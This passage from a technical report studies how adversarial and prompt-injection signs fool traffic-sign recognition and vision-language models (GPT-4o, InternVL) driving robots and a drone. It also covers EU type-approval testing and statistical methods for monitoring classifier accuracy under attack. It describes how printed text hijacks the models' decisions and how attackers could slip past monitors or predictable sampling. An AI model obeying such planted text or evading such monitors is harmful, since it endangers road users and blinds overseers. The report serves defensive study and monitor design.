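| Robotic car, GPT-4o, text beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, InternVL, text on the robot ahead | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, InternVL, text beside the route | 17.4% | 42.1% |

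These figures count the model's answers to images, and for the robotic car they appear to come from photographs taken by its camera, not from completed drives. The model's decisions controlled a moving vehicle in only one simulation, which used a drone. The drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no attack, but chose the other roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a misleading sign. The headline of The Decoder's article, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, overstates the evidence, since the study did not test a full-size car.

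GPT-4o could identify the danger and still make the wrong decision. In one answer about the robotic car, it described moving forward as a possible cause of a collision, but then treated the printed sign as an indication that going ahead was safe.

This failure differs from a misread sign because the model read the words correctly, so a monitor that checked only the reading would not raise an alarm. A detector that looks for unnatural pixel patterns might also find nothing, because plain printed text is a normal part of a street. The monitor would have to check whether the car should obey the text, or whether the chosen action is safe. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that attacks of this kind can probably never be ruled out, because language models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

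### What official tests measure

Before a car model goes on sale in the European Union, it must pass an official check called type approval, which includes a test of how well the car determines the speed limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the requirements for intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or limits the car's speed. The car may use its camera, electronic maps or both. In a test drive on public roads, it must determine the limit correctly for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways.

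This test measures true accuracy, since the testers know the right limits, but it counts distance instead of frames or signs. Suppose a test route is 100 km long and includes 20 km of urban roads. A car that misreads ten urban signs, each valid for 200 metres, has the wrong limit for 2 km and passes, while a car that misreads one motorway sign valid for 12 km fails.

The requirements apply only to signs that are uncovered and have no significant damage affecting their appearance, such as vandalism. The camera must have an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second. The requirements also exclude blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain and snow. They do not mention adversarial signs, and most signs with visible stickers would probably count as vandalised. A car can therefore meet the 90% standard without being tested on an altered sign.

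Manufacturers must keep the system this reliable for at least 14 years after they build the car, but the data they have to report would not show a fall in accuracy. They report how much drivers use the system and how often drivers override the speed limit it determines. Drivers may override a limit because the car misread the sign or because they want to drive faster, and the override rate does not separate the two.

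The regulation does require the car to display a signal when a failure prevents the system from meeting the requirements, for example when something blocks the sensor. The car must also make clear when it has no speed limit available, and show any assumed limit with a question mark. These signals don't alert the driver when the system reports a wrong limit with high confidence.

Map data could provide a partial check, because a sticker on a sign does not change the map. If the camera reads 80 on a road where the map gives 30, the mismatch suggests that one of them is wrong. But maps often lack the temporary signs at roadworks, which the European Commission expects cars to recognise, so the map should not always override the camera. For 12 of the 13 brands with camera-based TSR, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system combines the camera with other sources.

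None of the reports on these road tests describes a correctness monitor running in a production car. Manufacturers may use one internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do or how well it tracks accuracy.

These studies also don't document an attack on a production car's sign recogniser by anyone other than researchers. That is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the display has little reason to suspect sabotage, and some attacks leave no trace. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists physical attacks on sign recognition that use lasers and shadows, and the sign looks unchanged once the light or shadow is gone.

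## Measuring accuracy from a random sample of labelled images

A car's camera may record an attack that leaves no trace on the sign. If the operator stores the images and the classifier's answers, people can later label a random sample of the images and count how many answers were right. Because the sample is random, the fraction that were right is a valid estimate of accuracy on all the stored images, whatever the attacker did.

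### Why the attack cannot bias the estimate

Once the classifier has answered, every image $i$ in a batch of $N$ has a fixed value $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. True accuracy is the average of these values. If someone draws one image $I$ and every image has the same chance, the expected value of the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_I]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1N\,c_i=\mathrm{Acc}.$$

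The average over $n$ such draws has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased. All the randomness comes from the draw, so this holds however many images the attacker has altered, and even if the attacker has reproduced normal softmax outputs exactly, which defeats every monitor that uses only those outputs. The attack changes some of the $c_i$, and the sample then gives an estimate of their new average.

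Suppose 129 of 300 sampled answers are right. The estimate is 43%, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 49%.

The operator also has to decide what to sample. A sample of cropped signs measures the classifier's accuracy but leaves out signs that the detector missed. To include those, people must search whole frames for signs. The operator can instead sample signs that the cars have passed and check what each car displayed. This measures accuracy per sign, which accuracy per frame may not show.

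The sample is no longer random if labellers discard images they cannot read, and attacked images may be among the hardest to read. Suppose labellers draw 300 images, discard 30 and find that the model classified 243 of the other 270 correctly. Its apparent accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on the full sample could be anywhere from 81% to 91%, depending on how many of the discarded images it classified correctly.

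The attacker must also be unable to predict which images will be sampled. If a car uploads every thousandth image, malicious software in the car can leave those images unaltered. Someone who puts stickers on signs can avoid the roads that a survey vehicle regularly visits. Choosing the sample at random after the cars have recorded the images prevents both.

The labeller must be able to tell what each sign really is. This can be difficult with a crop of 15 × 15 pixels, so labellers may need the whole frame, later frames or a visit to the site. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that wrong labels can make a network look better or worse than it is. If labellers make unrelated mistakes on 1% of signs, a classifier that is 97.3% accurate will appear to be about 96.3% accurate. If an altered sign misleads the labeller and the classifier in the same way,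 the classifier's error will count as a correct answer.

### Using a monitor to save labels

A monitor can make the estimate more precise even if nobody knows whether an attack has fooled it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine cheap predictions for many cases with accurate labels for a few. To apply this to a classifier, let $s_i$ be the monitor's score for image $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $S$ be the random sample of $n$ labelled images. The estimate is

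$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j\in S}(c_j-s_j).$$

The first term is the mean score over all the images. The second measures how far the scores were from the truth on the sample and corrects the mean for that error.

Suppose an attack has fooled the monitor, so that the mean score for 30,000 images is 0.92. In a random sample of 300 of these images, the mean score is also 0.92, but only 43% of the answers are right. The estimate is $0.92+(0.43-0.92)=43\%$. If the sampled images had a mean score of 0.90 instead, the estimate would be 45%, because the formula corrects for the sample having slightly too many low-scoring images.

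The standard error is approximately the standard deviation of the differences $c_j-s_j$ divided by $\sqrt n$. The unlabelled images add a small term that hardly matters with 30,000 of them. Without a monitor, the standard error depends instead on the standard deviation of the $c_j$, which is $\sqrt{0.43\times0.57}=0.495$.

| Standard deviation of the differences | 95% margin with 300 labels | Labels needed for the same margin without a monitor |
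|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | ±5.7 points | about 290 |
| 0.30 | ±3.4 points | about 820 |

The monitor doesn't reduce the number of labels needed when the standard deviation is 0.50, but at 0.30 each label is as informative as about 2.7 labels without the monitor. A monitor that scores every image either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.30 if it is wrong on about 9% of the images and mistakes in the two directions are equally common.

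If a monitor gives every image a score of 0.92, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.495, the same as without a monitor, so precision doesn't change. A monitor can also reduce precision if it gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones, as confidence often does under PGD. With scores of 0.8 for all right answers and 1.0 for all wrong ones, the standard deviation is 0.59. The estimate is still unbiased, but 300 labels give only as much precision as about 210 would without the monitor.

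Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) address this in *PPI++* by multiplying the scores in both terms by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 leaves the monitor out. They choose the weight from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible, so with a large enough sample a bad monitor should do almost no harm. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even when the predictions are biased. Choosing the weight from the same labels adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

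The monitor must not be trained on the labels used to correct it. If it had memorised the 300 labels, every difference on the sample would be zero, and so would the correction, however wrong the monitor was on other images. Shao and colleagues' monitor retrains on its new labels, so those labels cannot also provide the correction. It also selects them by entropy, so they aren't a random sample. An operator could use the monitor before retraining or label a separate random sample. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses labels more efficiently by rotating them between training and correction, so that no model is corrected with labels it was trained on.

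Some methods that combine unlabelled images with a random sample of labelled ones lack this protection. Shanmugam and colleagues give each unlabelled case the same weight as a labelled one when they fit their model of classifier scores. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and 20 labelled ones, a pattern that an attacker has created in the unlabelled scores could outweigh the labels that contradict it.

### Labelling suspicious images more often

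When accuracy is high, random sampling uses most of its labels on easy images. Active testing, a method from Kossen and colleagues, is more likely to select images that the classifier will probably get wrong, as predicted by a helper model. It then gives those images less weight in the estimate.

Suppose a monitor marks 3,000 of 30,000 signs as suspicious. An operator labels 150 of them and finds 120 errors, then labels 150 of the other 27,000 and finds 3. The suspicious signs make up a tenth of the batch but half the sample, so each gets a weight of $0.1/0.5=0.2$. Each of the others gets $0.9/0.5=1.8$. The estimated error rate is

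$$\frac{120\times0.2+3\times1.8}{300}=9.8\%.$$

Counting the errors without weights would give 41%. Labelling only suspicious signs would give 80%, and no weighting could correct that figure, because the sample would include none of the other 27,000 signs.

Kossen and colleagues choose images one at a time and never choose the same one twice, which requires a slightly different weight. Let $u_m$ be the average chance among the images still unlabelled, divided by the chance that the $m$-th chosen image had. With $M$ labels in total, the weight of that image is

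$$v_m=u_m+\frac{M-m}{N-m}\,(1-u_m).$$

When all the remaining images have the same chance, $u_m$ is 1 and so is every weight, as in ordinary random sampling.

With a good helper model, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The helper was a group of networks trained separately on the classifier's training data. When Kossen and colleagues used the classifier's own entropy instead, active testing did worse than random sampling for an ordinary network trained on only 250 images. Sampling by entropy gave images that the classifier had misclassified with high confidence far too low a chance of being chosen for labelling.

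An attacker can create many such errors. Suppose 3,000 of 30,000 signs are altered and misread, but the helper gives each of them a twentieth of the average chance of selection. A sample of 300 will contain 1.5 altered signs on average, each with a weight of about 20, so each adds 6.7 points to the estimated error rate. About 22% of samples will contain none, so their estimates will leave out the attack. Active testing is still unbiased here, but a single estimate can be badly wrong and its calculated margin of error much too small.

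One remedy is to choose half the images uniformly at random. Every image then has at least half the average chance of being chosen, so no weight is much above 2 and the sample is expected to contain at least 15 altered signs. Kossen and colleagues use a milder version of this, setting a minimum chance for every image.

Even without an attack, the helper model can be too poor to justify uneven sampling. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that random sampling was more accurate than active testing on two large sets of photographs, probably because the helper predicted the classifier's losses badly. They then combined active testing with prediction-powered inference. A second model labels every image, and the method uses those labels to predict each loss. It subtracts this prediction from the actual loss and applies the weights only to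 the difference. Large weights then distort the estimate less because they multiply smaller numbers. With 500 labels, the combined method beat random sampling on both sets in almost every setting, although it estimated average loss rather than accuracy.

### When attackers alter one sign in a thousand

Labelling a few hundred images is enough to notice that accuracy has fallen to 43%, but not to notice a rare attack. If a classifier has 97.3% accuracy and an attacker makes it misread one sign in a thousand, accuracy falls only to about 97.2%.

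To detect a drop of size $d$ between two periods, an operator needs about

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

random labels in each period, where $p$ is the usual accuracy. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With $p=0.973$ and $d=0.001$,

$$n=\frac{2\times0.973\times0.027\times7.84}{0.000001}\approx410{,}000.$$

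At ten seconds per image, labelling the sample for one period would take more than 1,100 hours. With a monitor that made each label as informative as 2.7 labels without it, about 150,000 labels would be enough. Even a rise in labelling mistakes from 1.0% to 1.1% would look the same as the attack.

If the attacker alters one sign in a hundred, the drop in accuracy is ten times as large, and the operator needs only about 5,000 labels in each period. This figure allows for the higher error rate in the second period.

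Rare attacks are hard to detect from average accuracy because the classifier already misreads 27 signs in every thousand without any attack. Asking the labellers to report visible tampering avoids this problem. If one sign in a thousand is attacked, a random sample of 3,000 images has a 95% chance of including at least one attacked sign. This method works only if people can see the alteration, which they often can with stickers but much less often with small digital changes.

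### Sampling by place or type of sign

An error rate of one in a thousand may also mean that every car misreads the same sign. Suppose a fleet records 30 readings at each of 1,000 places, and an attacker has put a sticker on one sign that fools the classifier every time. A random sample of 300 readings has about a 26% chance of including any from that place. Labelling one reading from each place takes 1,000 labels and is certain to include the altered sign.

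The 1,000 labels will also reveal about 27 ordinary errors, so the operator needs to find out which of the 28 places has a lasting problem. The operator can do this with three more labels at each place, or 84 more labels in all. If ordinary errors are independent, there is about a 1 in 50,000 chance that all three extra readings at a place are wrong, whereas at the attacked sign they are all wrong. Worn or half-hidden signs will also produce repeated errors, but an operator would want to know about those too.

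This is a form of stratified sampling, which divides the images into groups and samples at random within each. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of all readings and its sample has accuracy $a_h$, the estimate of overall accuracy is $\sum_h W_h a_h$. Kossen and colleagues cite earlier work that groups images by the classifier's confidence. An attack can change that confidence, and so move an image to another group, but it cannot change where the car was.

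Grouping by type of sign helps when an attacker concentrates on one type. Suppose stop signs are 2% of all signs and receive every attack. If one sign in a thousand is attacked, then one stop sign in twenty is attacked, and accuracy on stop signs falls from 97.3% to 92.4%. Detecting this drop takes about 320 labelled stop signs in each period, instead of 410,000 labelled signs of all types.

An operator who doesn't know which type to watch has to test all 43 types in GTSRB. Allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm for each type would produce about two false alarms on average each time all the types are tested. Keeping the overall chance to 5% requires a stricter limit for each type, and about 680 labels per type, or some 29,000 in total. The operator also has to group the signs by their true type, using a map for example, because grouping them by the classifier's answer would put a stop sign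 misread as a speed limit among the speed limits.

### Watching accuracy as labels arrive

The sample-size formula assumes one comparison between two periods, but an operator would probably prefer to check after every batch of labels. Doing this with an ordinary test causes too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for one to occur. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a test with a false alarm rate of 10% and found that repeated checking soon raised the rate above 10%.

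Their own method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks:

1. Before release, use labelled reference images to calculate an upper limit $U$ on the classifier's normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 points, for increases that are too small to matter.
3. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower limit $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began. This limit is wide enough to hold at all times together with a chosen probability.
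4. Raise an alarm when $L_t$ is greater than $U$ plus the tolerance.

If the two limits fail with probabilities of at most 2% and 3%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test allows the error rate to drift in any way and the labels to arrive late. Unlike the batch tests that compare images, it responds only to errors. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that some kinds of blur and distortion had little effect on the classifier's accuracy, but shifting the digits, which hardly affects how well people can read them, consistently triggered an alarm.

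However, an average error rate taken since monitoring began responds slowly to a new attack. Suppose the error rate is 2.7% for the first 1,000 labels and then rises to 12.4% because an attacker fools the classifier on a tenth of the signs. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average crosses the 7.7% limit only after about 1,060 more labels, and the statistical margins delay the alarm further. If the attack began after 10,000 labels instead, crossing the limit would take about 10,600 more. An attack on one sign in a thousand would never push the average over the limit.

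Starting a new test at every step shortens this delay, because the most recent tests contain few old labels. However, it also weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the average time until a false alarm. If each test has a false alarm probability of $\delta$, this average is at least $1/\delta$ steps. With one step a day and $\delta=0.001$, the average is at least 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

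A monitor can also reduce the delay by using unlabelled images. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the sequential test with prediction-powered inference and applies it to CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise. At each step, the combined method used one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, which a larger network provisionally labelled. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version using only the labelled images did so at about step 800. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have lengthened both delays.

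A label-free method raised no alarm during the experiment. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) reports more success with another label-free method on several kinds of accidental change. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods rely on assumptions about the classifier's calibration that are hard to check. An attacker can also make these assumptions false.

None of these studies of prediction-powered inference, active testing and sequential monitoring used adversarial images or recordings from cars. The closest test is the random sampling that Shao and colleagues did from their attacked signs, but it didn't involve a monitor's scores or a continuing stream.

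Driving data would also be a problem for the sequential test, which assumes that the labelled cases are independent, because successive frames of one sign tend to produce the same error. The operator can avoid this problem by drawing one reading at random from each successive thousand. The draws are then independent even though the frames are not, and the test tracks the average error rate over all the readings.
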